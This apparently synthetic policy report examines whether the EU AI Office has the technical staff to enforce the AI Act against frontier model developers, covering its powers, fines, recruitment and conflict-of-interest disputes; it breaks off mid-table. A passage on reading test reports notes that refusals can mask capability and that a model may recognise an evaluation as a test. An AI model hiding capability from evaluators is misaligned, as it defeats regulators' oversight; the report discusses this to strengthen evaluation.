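# Can EU institutions keep pace with frontier AI? Technical expertise and regulatory capacity in the AI Office

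## What the AI Office is and what keeping pace would mean

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models on the European market. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and also enforces them directly against companies in a few fields, especially competition policy. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to demand documents from the developers of models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, test their models, require them to withdraw a model from the market, and fine them. The Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force in August 2024.

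*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts the AI Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But the Office needs staff to use these powers, and the models change within months. What the law allows the Office to do is much clearer than whether it can work at anything like that speed inside a large public administration.

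### General-purpose models and systemic risk

The AI Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A system is what a person uses, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A model is the trained component inside it. A model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act. Most of the Act concerns systems, which it grades by risk. It bans a few practices, puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses such as law enforcement or border control, requires chatbots and deepfakes to carry a disclosure, and leaves the rest alone.

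A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The legal definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models that a company is using for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. This exception matters for a supervisor trying to keep up, because developers usually keep their newest models in-house for some time before release.

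The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* justifies regulating the models themselves, rather than only the products, on the grounds that many later systems are built on them. A flaw in a model can appear in every product that uses it, and the company selling the product may be unable to find the flaw or fix it.

The Act adds a stricter tier for models that pose systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread from the model to everything downstream of it. The full wording, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also covers a significant impact on the EU market from a model's reach alone. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model falls into this tier if technical tests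 show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

In practice, a simpler rule decides many cases. The law presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. A developer can calculate this number before anyone has tested the model, but it measures the computation used in training and only indirectly what the model can do. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it out of date.

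Providers of all general-purpose models have duties under Article 53 of the Act, chiefly to document the model, give the companies building on it the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weak points. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet these duties.

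The AI Office supervises these duties for the whole Union. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes it as the sole competent authority for providers of general-purpose models. By contrast, data protection authorities in 27 countries enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Christoph argues that this fragmentation slowed enforcement, with some authorities short of resources and inconsistent in applying the law, and that central enforcement avoids the problem. Staffing 27 separate teams would also be hard because few people can evaluate a frontier model. But if the AI Office is slow, no national authority can step in and supervise the model instead.

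### Inside the AI Office

The Commission created the Office by the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, some months before the AI Act became law. *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024) places it within the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's digital department. Because the Office is part of a department rather than an independent agency like the EU's medicines regulator, it is subject to the Commission's ordinary hierarchy, budget and hiring rules.

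The Act assigns preliminary talks with companies and evaluations to the AI Office, and formal requests and fines to the Commission. Because the Office is part of the Commission, this division may be little more than a formality. Still, the specialists who understand a model are not necessarily the people who make the final decision about it.

In June 2024 the Office had five units and two adviser posts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). The "AI Safety" unit was to evaluate models with systemic risk and work out with industry how to reduce those risks. "Regulation and Compliance" was to work with the member states so that they apply the Act consistently. The other three units covered research and robotics, investment and innovation policy, and beneficial uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis. One adviser was to cover international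 affairs, and the other, the Lead Scientific Advisor, was to bring expertise to the oversight of general-purpose models. The posts of Lead Scientific Advisor and head of the AI Safety unit were vacant at the time.

By May 2026 the Office had added a sixth unit, for AI in health and life science, and the European Commission's *European AI Office* put its total staff at more than 125. That figure includes administrative assistants and economists as well as lawyers and technology specialists, and four of the six units, judging by their titles, exist mainly to promote AI in Europe. Besides supervising the developers of frontier models, the Office supports start-ups, runs a programme for generative AI in 14 industrial sectors and represents the Commission in international talks. Combining these roles has some benefit, since officials who fund and follow research hear about new techniques early.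 But only a fraction of the Office supervises frontier AI, and that work has to compete for management's attention with work that is politically more welcome.

The Office's job has also grown. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act to simplify it, makes the Office the exclusive supervisor of many AI systems as well as models. It now oversees systems whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and the courts, and it oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority suspects a breach by one of these systems and refers the case to the Office, the Office has at most four months to say whether it will act.

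### The powers, from mildest to most severe

The Act gives the Commission escalating powers over model providers, starting with requests for information. Under *Article 91*, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and for anything further it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act fixes no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one for each request. It can also send a request when the scientific panel asks for one. Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, in effect a formal conversation.

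The next step is a model evaluation, meaning structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. *Article 92* lets the AI Office conduct one on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may check the provider's compliance, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert, and the text does not require it to wait for documents first. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing, and may demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API (the interface through which outside software sends a model queries) or other technical means.

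The Commission can then require changes under Article 93, by requesting that a provider meet its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid such a request by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission finds them adequate, it can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask for measures against a systemic risk only if a model evaluation has given rise to a "serious and substantiated concern". An office that cannot test a frontier model, or find someone to do it on its behalf, will therefore have trouble using this power. Oddly, this condition does not apply to withdrawing a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate", but it is hard to imagine the Commission defending a withdrawal in court without similar evidence.

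The Commission can back all of this with fines, which *Article 101* caps at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

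The 3% ceiling is often confused with two other percentages. The 7% in many headlines is the maximum for prohibited practices, such as social scoring, and does not apply to the duties of model providers; Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets the tiers side by side. In the text in force, Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling even to a provider that ignores a request for information or refuses access to its model. Christoph gives 1% for these cases, but that tier belongs to a different article, on misleading information given to national authorities and certification bodies. A company that refuses to cooperate with the AI Office therefore risks a maximum fine three times as high as Christoph's figure suggests.

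The AI Office can carry out on-site inspections, copy records, question staff and seal premises for the AI systems that the Omnibus placed under its supervision. The one gap is that Articles 91 to 93 contain nothing comparable for the models themselves. For models, the Commission has to request what it needs and rely on what the provider hands over, so it needs people who know what to ask for.

### The timetable

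The Act takes effect in stages, and the Omnibus moved some of them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | The duties extend to models already on the market before August 2025 |
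| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses such as employment and law enforcement (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

For the first year, the AI Office could discuss model providers' legal duties with them but could not enforce those duties. The Omnibus did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. It mainly postponed the high-risk rules because, according to its preamble, technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to apply them. It also gave providers of generative AI systems already on the market four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to mark their output as AI-generated, and gave member states until 2 August 2027 to open regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing new systems. The Commission proposed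 the postponement in November 2025, and the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for the high-risk rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

### Regulatory capacity and the pacing problem

Regulatory capacity means the staff, knowledge, money, information and legal powers that a regulator can use in practice, as distinct from the powers it has on paper. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, listed the EU's "high regulatory capacity" among the reasons to expect its AI rules to spread abroad. In that passage, they chiefly meant the ability to produce well-crafted regulation. Supervising a model developer also requires other abilities, such as reading a company's safety report and seeing which test is missing. Christoph, writing three months before the enforcement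 powers began, judged the Office significantly under-resourced for its mandate.

The legislators seem to have partly shared this worry. A new paragraph in the Act entitles the Office to "adequate resources", subject to the budget procedure. The Omnibus's preamble calls for enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. But a preamble guides how a law is read without creating obligations, so the call for technical staff is weaker than the entitlement to resources.

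The pacing problem is the tendency of law and regulators to change more slowly than the technology they govern. The American legal scholar Gary Marchant and colleagues popularized the term with a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. The concept builds on what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can easily control a technology while it is young but cannot yet foresee its harms, and that by the time the harms are clear, the technology is too entrenched to change easily.

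The AI Act is an example of the pacing problem. The Commission's April 2021 proposal did not include general-purpose models, as Smuha notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), its popularity surprised EU legislators, and they wrote the chapter on general-purpose models during negotiations. The Commission could not compel a model provider to do anything until three years and eight months after ChatGPT's release.

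The law does not always fall behind technology, because a broadly worded rule can cover developments its drafters did not foresee. The Commission considers that AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf, need no category of their own because the existing definitions of "system" and "model" already cover them. If that is right, legislators did not need to change the law when agents arrived. That left the work to the supervisor, who has to know what agents can do and what the law's general duties require of them.

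To keep pace, a regulator therefore has to do four things in time, and it can manage one while failing at another.

The AI Office must notice developments such as a new model, an unexpected capability or an incident. The Act provides channels for this, including incident reports from providers and qualified alerts from the scientific panel, and officials can also follow the research.

The AI Office must understand what it has noticed. Someone has to judge whether a result is alarming or routine, whether the company's own tests were any good, and what the model might do in other hands. The Act sets no deadline for this step, and a shortage of technical staff would show here first.

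The AI Office must choose which of its escalating enforcement measures to use, and act while that measure can still make a difference. For example, an order to restrict a model has less effect once the model's successor is on sale.

It must also revise its rules, and how long that takes depends on the instrument. The Commission can rewrite its own guidance fairly freely. It must adopt a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, to change the 10^25 threshold. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. More fundamental changes need a new law. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, even with a pressing deadline.

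This report applies these four criteria to each case between 2024 and 2026, beginning with the first recruitment rounds and ending with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and the first requests for information.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, give an idea of how fast the technology is moving. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and four years later GPT-4o had reached only about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power, as François Chollet, who designed the test, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Nearly all of the rise came in the year the AI Act became law. A high score on puzzles does not make a model dangerous, and the AI safety unit would need other tests to judge systemic risk.

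Another way to measure progress is by the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish without help, counted as the time a skilled person would need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested agents on tasks mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of the tasks the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Omnibus took longer than that doubling time to become law.

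## The argument for technical staff inside the regulator

When a technology outpaces the law, officials have to make decisions that no legislator foresaw. The case for putting scientists inside the AI Office starts there. In steps, it runs like this:

1. Frontier AI changes faster than legislators can rewrite rules, so the law leaves a lot to the regulator's judgement.
2. That judgement needs current technical knowledge, for example to set a compute threshold or to tell a sound evaluation from a weak one.
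3. Most people with this knowledge work for the companies that the regulator supervises.
4. Advice from outside arrives too late, or comes from experts who have not seen the confidential evidence.

The conclusion is that the regulator needs scientists and engineers who work in the same teams as lawyers and policy officers and share in their decisions.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and runs the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, used a version of this argument in March 2024 to attract applicants to the Office. Its notice described an Office that "bridges the gap between the scientific and policymaking communities" and draws on international networks so that regulation can keep up with AI. This gap is between what researchers know about AI systems and what officials can understand, trust and use in time. The new specialists would investigate possible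 infringements in "multi-disciplinary case teams". As a recruitment notice, it is evidence only of what the Office hoped to become.

In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written for the think tank Centre for Future Generations when the Office was a little over 100 days old, Petropoulos and Reddel called talent "the number one bottleneck". They argued that nobody yet knew how to establish whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, so the Office would have to work it out, and that this would take people of the highest calibre at every level "from scientific advisors to policy officers". They did not compare talent with money, legal powers or political backing, so the ranking is their judgement rather than a finding.

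### How much the law leaves to judgement

Several of the AI Act's central terms have no fixed technical meaning. An official cannot tell from the phrase "serious and substantiated concern", for example, how bad a test result must be to qualify. Even the compute threshold, a plain number, needs updating.

Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, gave a reason to expect this. Experts disagree so widely about the course of AI that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to forecast which rules governments will need. Stix also argued that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and that when something unexpected happens governments tend to use what they already have because that is quicker than building something new. If so, an office's initial mix of staff matters more than it seems to at the time. The European Parliament asked in 2017 and again in 2019 for a European AI agency that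 would supply technical, legal and ethical expertise, but the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act did not include one.

Officials can enforce much of the Act without technical judgement. For example, an official who doesn't know how to train a model can still check whether a provider has published a summary of its training data. The argument for hiring scientists applies mainly to the stricter tier of rules, which covers models with systemic risk.

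### Setting a threshold and reading a test report

If better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with a third of the computation, a model that used to need 10^25 operations would need about 3.3 × 10^24. It would fall below the compute threshold and no longer trigger the legal presumption, though it would be just as capable. The Commission could lower the threshold, but setting it too low would also catch many weaker models. To choose a number, someone has to estimate how fast efficiency is improving and whether the largest models benefit as much as small ones. They also have to decide how to treat the computation a model uses while answering, which the threshold does not count, even though it raised o3's puzzle scores.

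Revising a threshold takes technical knowledge, but not necessarily the regulator's own. The work is slow and mostly public, and the Commission could contract a university to produce the estimates, so the need to revise thresholds is a fairly weak argument for hiring scientists.

Reading a company's test report is much harder to outsource. A developer might report to the AI Office that its new model cannot break into a corporate network without human help, on the grounds that the model failed in all 20 simulated break-ins.

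A lawyer working alone can check quite a lot of this, including whether the report arrived on time and contains everything the Act and the Code of Practice require. Version numbers and dates may reveal that the company tested an earlier model than the one it sells. The lawyer can also compare the company's procedure with the one it promised to follow, and find out who ran the tests and who paid them. Other documents may contradict the report. For example, a brochure might advertise the same model to security firms for simulated attacks, which would be damaging and which a lawyer could spot without an engineer. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of who should evaluate advanced AI, assigns this kind of check to compliance auditors. It calls the check a governance audit, which is a mostly qualitative review of documents on risk management, responsibilities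 and emergency plans.

Even if all of that is in order, the conclusion can still be wrong. Someone who has run such tests would ask what tools the model had. A model that only answers questions may fail at a task it could manage with a command line, a scanner and a record of its earlier attempts. The tester would also ask how many of the 20 failures were refusals. Companies train models to decline harmful requests, so a refusal shows that the training worked that time, not that the model would fail if a user got around the training.

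The number of attempts also matters. If a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. For *p* = 0.14 that is about 5%, so 20 failures are not enough to confidently rule out a success rate of one in seven. Even a model that succeeds only one time in twenty has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a real attacker can often make that many.

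A lawyer who knows some statistics could do that calculation. An evaluator should also check the logs for runs in which the simulated network crashed or the time limit cut the model off, and for signs that the model had recognised the exercise as a test. These checks are harder to learn from a textbook, and people learn to make them when their own tests go wrong.

These questions also affect what information the Office requests. The useful items here are the full transcripts, the list of tools, and results from a version of the model without the refusal training. The lawyer probably would not think to ask for these, despite knowing how to demand them. If the Office later tests the model itself, it needs people who can choose or build the tests, connect them to the model and interpret the results. Stein and colleagues assume that gathering evidence on a single threat can take up to a dozen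 auditors.

Technical knowledge of this kind goes out of date, which is a problem for a plan that relies on hiring it. At the pace METR measured, the tasks that agents can complete become about eleven times longer in two years. Someone who left a developer two years ago has never worked with the current generation of models from the inside. Some skills last longer, such as recognising when small samples or uncounted refusals make a result misleading, but the rest need practice. Stein and colleagues advise government institutes to build expertise by carrying out audits, and they note that public bodies in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity learned through continued access to companies' information. If an office hired good testers and then had them read reports all day, they would gradually lose their testing skills.

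### Who has the knowledge

Petropoulos and Reddel thought it highly unlikely that any EU institution already employed a scientist qualified to be the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor, and noted that a suitable candidate could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading AI company. Companies also have reasons not to share what they know. Stein and colleagues cite as precedents oil companies' research on climate change and the information that financial auditors withheld in the Enron scandal.

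Knowledge of a particular model is different from knowledge of how to test models. The developer holds nearly all the information about how it trained a new model, what its internal tests found and which problems it has not fixed. Recruitment does not change this, because a former employee knows last year's model and has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. To learn about a specific model, the Office depends on its powers to demand documents and access.

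Skill in testing models is more widely spread. Universities and nonprofits such as METR do this research. Stein and colleagues suggest that auditors develop their methods on models that anyone can download and then apply them to closed ones. The skill the Office most needs to hire is therefore only partly concentrated in the companies it regulates. This helps the Office, because a recruit from a university is less likely to own shares in one of those companies, such as OpenAI.

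### What outside experts can and cannot replace

The argument for employing scientists is weakest on outside advice. The Commission can appoint independent testers and consult the scientific panel, so it may not need scientists on its own staff.

The usual arguments for employing technical staff, rather than hiring outside experts, are delay and secrecy. A public body has to run a tender before it can hire an outside auditor, and the auditor may then need a security clearance to see the evidence. Stein and colleagues list both problems, but they consider publicly appointed experts, as well as a public body's own staff, suitable for the most sensitive tests. They propose a standing pool of accredited experts with framework agreements that speed up each appointment, and they imagine a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the company under review. On this view, late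 advice and missing access result from bad contracts, which a regulator can improve. The Commission already buys some expertise from contractors.

The AI Office cannot contract out the job of noticing that there is something to ask. In the break-in example, an outside expert could have found the uncounted refusals within a day, but only if someone in the Office had doubted the report and sent it out. The Office also needs people to write the specification, judge the contractor's work, and be present when the lawyers decide how much a finding will support in court. These tasks require a few experienced people with real influence over cases. They do not by themselves justify a large laboratory inside the Commission, and one can accept the argument for embedded staff and still think that most of the testing should happen elsewhere.

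### What other regulators employ

Stein and colleagues offer the best available comparison with older industries. They studied nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU that covers large online platforms. The American regimes range from aircraft certification and medical software to company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The study rated each industry on several factors, including how uncertain its risks are, how much harm outsiders could suffer, what it costs to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. The measures were rough. For instance, the study judged the uncertainty of risks partly by the length of the relevant international standards, and the rarity of auditors' skills by their salaries. It then compared the ratings with how much of the work of developing audit methods, collecting evidence and judging it a public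 body does itself.

Public bodies do more of the auditing themselves where the risks are severe or uncertain and where a few companies dominate the market. Those that audit directly also employ more technical specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which assesses complex products such as medical devices, specialists make up more than 70% of audit teams. Stein and colleagues found that a public body can rely more on generalists when it oversees private auditors, since its staff then check auditors and procedures rather than the technology.

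Their own staffing figures for seven of the regimes only partly support this. The table lists the regimes roughly from the most critical and concentrated industry to the least. "Scaled" means adjusted to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, about $25 billion.

| Regime (Stein and colleagues) | Public auditing staff | Scaled | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
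| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Securities | 30 | under 30 | 0–20% |
| Telecoms devices | under 30 | under 30 | 20–40% |
| Accounting | under 30 | under 30 | 70–90% |

In accounting, private firms do most of the auditing, yet specialists make up as large a share of the public staff as they do for medical devices. Nuclear cybersecurity, where the public body is heavily involved, has a lower share than either. The difference is much clearer in absolute numbers. Medical devices have 840 specialists (70% of 1,200 staff), while accounting has fewer than 30 staff of any kind. So a regulator that oversees private auditors can manage with far fewer specialists, but the share in accounting suggests that the few staff it has may still need to be specialists.

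The study describes how regimes are set up and does not measure how well they work, so the FDA's figure does not prove that specialists make its audits better. The staffing estimates are also very loose. The study concludes that a jurisdiction like the EU or the US might need hundreds of auditing staff, but its scaled figures run from under 30 to 2,000, and it describes them as initial, rough approximations. The AI Office has more than 125 people, most of whom do other work, so it is probably well short of "hundreds", though the estimates are too rough to say precisely by how much.

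Making companies prove safety, instead of making the regulator prove danger, does not remove the regulator's need for scientists, because someone still has to judge whether a company has proved its case. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear, but the evidence is equally hard to interpret either way. The AI Act shifts part of this burden by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks. In the United States, makers of high-risk medical devices must show the FDA that a device is safe and effective before they can sell it, and more than 70% of the FDA's staff are specialists.

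A stronger objection is that governments could license private auditors, as they do for company accounts. Stein and colleagues accept much of this. They would let private firms audit companies' governance and security and run standard benchmarks, under public supervision. They would reserve tests that require access to a model's inner workings or touch on national security for public bodies and publicly appointed experts. Auditors whom a company selects and pays have an incentive to be lenient so that the company picks them again, and there are no settled tests for the most worrying capabilities that auditors could be licensed to perform. In industries including aviation and medical devices, public bodies first learned from direct access, then wrote more standard guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work. If AI follows the same path, the Office needs its scientists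 most in the early years.

### Expertise against independence

Petropoulos and Reddel praised the British and American institutes for trying to hire people with experience at frontier AI companies. A critic of industry influence would see the same experience as a liability. A specialist who has worked at a developer may own stock in it or agree with its view of which risks are serious. One who hopes to return may hesitate to challenge it. The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. This can happen without corruption if officials depend on the industry for their information, their assumptions and their next job.

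The sharpest recent dispute of this kind in Brussels was over Jim Hagemann Snabe, whom the Commission appointed as its special envoy for industrial AI on 3 June 2026. Snabe chairs the German industrial company Siemens and is a former chief executive of the software company SAP. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports that he was to advise Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, on how to increase the use of AI in European industry. A spokesperson defended the appointment by saying that Snabe had specific knowledge not readily available inside the Commission, according to Padovanews' *Hagemann Snabe's Influence on EU Policy*.

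Critics objected to Snabe's other positions but did not dispute that he knew the field. Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules only weeks before, Haeck wrote, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, complained that those who had fought the rules would now decide how Europe adopts AI. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that 41 centre-left members had asked the Commission to publish Snabe's mandate, his declaration of interests and its assessment of possible conflicts. Campaign groups added that Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a figure from The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest*. They relied on Article 11 of the EU's Staff Regulations, which bars officials from handling matters in which a personal interest could impair their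 independence and also covers special advisers.

The Commission replied that the post was unpaid and would end on 31 March 2027, and that Snabe would suspend his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and C3.ai, an American AI company. It saw no conflict in his role at Siemens, which he kept. The Commission also said he would work on innovation and have no part in legislation or regulation, according to Cuomo (2026), in *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special*. That separation is less clear than it sounds, because Virkkunen is responsible for the department that contains the AI Office, and the Office both promotes AI and supervises it.

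The Commission then made things worse by explaining little. In August it refused to release documents from its conflict-of-interest assessment, citing privacy (Borak, 2026, *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*). It also left a letter from four campaign groups unanswered from June onwards. On 10 September the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply to the groups (MLex, 2026, *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman*). Their letter listed further interests of Snabe's, including board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies power to data centres, and at the investment fund Temasek (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

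In November the inquiry turned to the appointment itself. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) concerns whether the Commission followed the Staff Regulations and its own rules on special advisers. Bertuzzi notes that in an earlier case, in 2015, the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to address conflict-of-interest concerns when it made the German politician Edmund Stoiber a special adviser.

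Snabe is a businessman who advises on industrial policy. He does not test models or work for the AI Office, so his case provides little direct evidence about hiring engineers. If anything, it supports hiring permanent staff over borrowing experts. A special adviser can chair a company while advising the Commission, whereas an engineer who joins the Office has to leave their old employer. The case more clearly shows a risk in the phrase "expertise not available inside the Commission". An institution that knows less can truthfully use that phrase more often, and is less able to notice when an expert's advice suits the expert's company.

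Keeping the experts outside the regulator does not remove the risk of industry influence either. Private standards bodies write the technical standards for the AI Act, and companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. A civil society organisation complained that these bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards, that they do not publish minutes, and that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests (International Ombudsman Institute, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Industry can influence a committee that does not disclose its members at least as easily as an official who has to declare interests.

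The remaining concern is staff who go back to industry. The Commission has long dealt with this in competition policy, where officials regularly leave for law firms. MLex's *EU Commission handled antitrust official's move to law firm properly, Ombudsman rules* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Ombudsman found "no maladministration" in the Commission's handling of a senior competition official's move to a law firm and a corporation. This is somewhat reassuring about the procedures. But a competition lawyer has hundreds of possible employers, while someone who tests frontier models has only a few, and the Office supervises several of those. A long ban on working for the companies it supervises would protect the Office's independence but drive away many of the people it wants to hire. Shorter contracts would keep its knowledge current but increase movement between the Office and industry.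 No staffing policy avoids this trade-off, though hiring from universities and nonprofits eases it.

### When expertise is not what is missing

More scientists would achieve little if the law or politics is what holds the Office back. Better testing would not extend the law to models that a company is still developing in-house. Politics may matter more. A commissioner who wants European companies to adopt AI quickly, or who fears a trade dispute with Washington, can ignore a sound evaluation. Political support also affects whether the Office can hire the scientists at all. Stein and colleagues argue that public bodies can build up capacity when the public cares about an industry's risks.

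Advocates of technical staff can concede most of this. Expertise does not create political will, but a commissioner who is willing to act still needs testers to produce the evidence that an order to reduce a systemic risk requires. Good evidence also makes inaction harder to defend, at least when it becomes public.

The two explanations imply different failures. An office short of expertise would accept the report of 20 failed break-ins or ask for the wrong documents, whereas one short of political support would find the flaw and write it up but then do nothing. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which has happened, because the requests, answers and evaluations are mostly confidential, and in both cases all they see is that the Commission has not acted.

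## Recruiting for the AI Office, 2024 to 2026

Most of the AI Office's dealings with companies are confidential, but outsiders can follow its recruitment because the Commission advertises the posts and has told members of the European Parliament how many people the Office employs. Between 2024 and 2026 the Office more than doubled in size and attracted some strong researchers. But it hired slowly, and the two posts meant to lead its technical work stayed empty, one for 18 months and the other for about two years.

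### From about 60 people to more than 140

The AI Office looked for technologists first. In March 2024, before the AI Act had become law, the Commission invited "technology specialists" to apply by the 27th. Applicants needed a master's degree in computer science, engineering or a similar field and one year of technical work, according to the notice on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Experience of testing models was an advantage but not required, which was sensible because few people had any at the time.

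On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced how it would organise the Office. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission planned to employ 140 people there and still had to recruit about 80 of them. The other 60 or so came from an existing AI unit, which was restructured to form the Office. The Office's head, Lucilla Sioli, had been an EU official since 1997. The Office therefore began as a team of Commission officials and needed to add scientists.

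By December 2024 the AI Office had about 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act itself, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had been a shadow rapporteur for the Act, complained that the Commission had promised 80 extra staff for the Act a year earlier. The Commission had apparently spread the new staff across other tasks, such as international coordination. It published its first call for lawyers and policy officers only that December, less than eight months before model providers' duties began.

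Hiring then sped up. The Office had 100 people in May 2025 and wanted 140 by the end of the year, according to *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (Kroet, 2025). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the most detailed account of this period, reports that the Office had more than 125 people in September 2025 and planned to add another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. Of the people hired by September, 27 were technology specialists from two recruitment rounds, in March and July 2024.

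In mid-2026 Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office had thus reached its original target about two years after announcing it, but was apparently short of the 160 planned for the end of 2025.

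The change in the safety unit matters more than the total. By mid-2026 that unit alone had more people than Voss had counted working on the whole AI Act 18 months earlier. Most of its staff were technical, so at least 20 or so people could plausibly read a test report the way a tester would. Their expertise leaned towards cybersecurity, which is more useful for some risks than others, since knowing how to attack a network is little help in judging whether a model could assist with a biological weapon.

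### Which figure counts what

Several similar numbers appeared in reports on the Office's staff in 2025 and 2026, and they are easy to mix up.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Additional staff the Office planned to hire | November 2025 |
| Over 40 | Staff of the AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen | Mid-2026 |
| 36 | Staff of the unit that evaluates models, according to the press | 28 July 2026 |
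| 38 | Additional people for the Office, announced as enforcement began | 31 July 2026 |
| About 40 | Contract posts the Commission expects to fill during 2027 | July 2026 |

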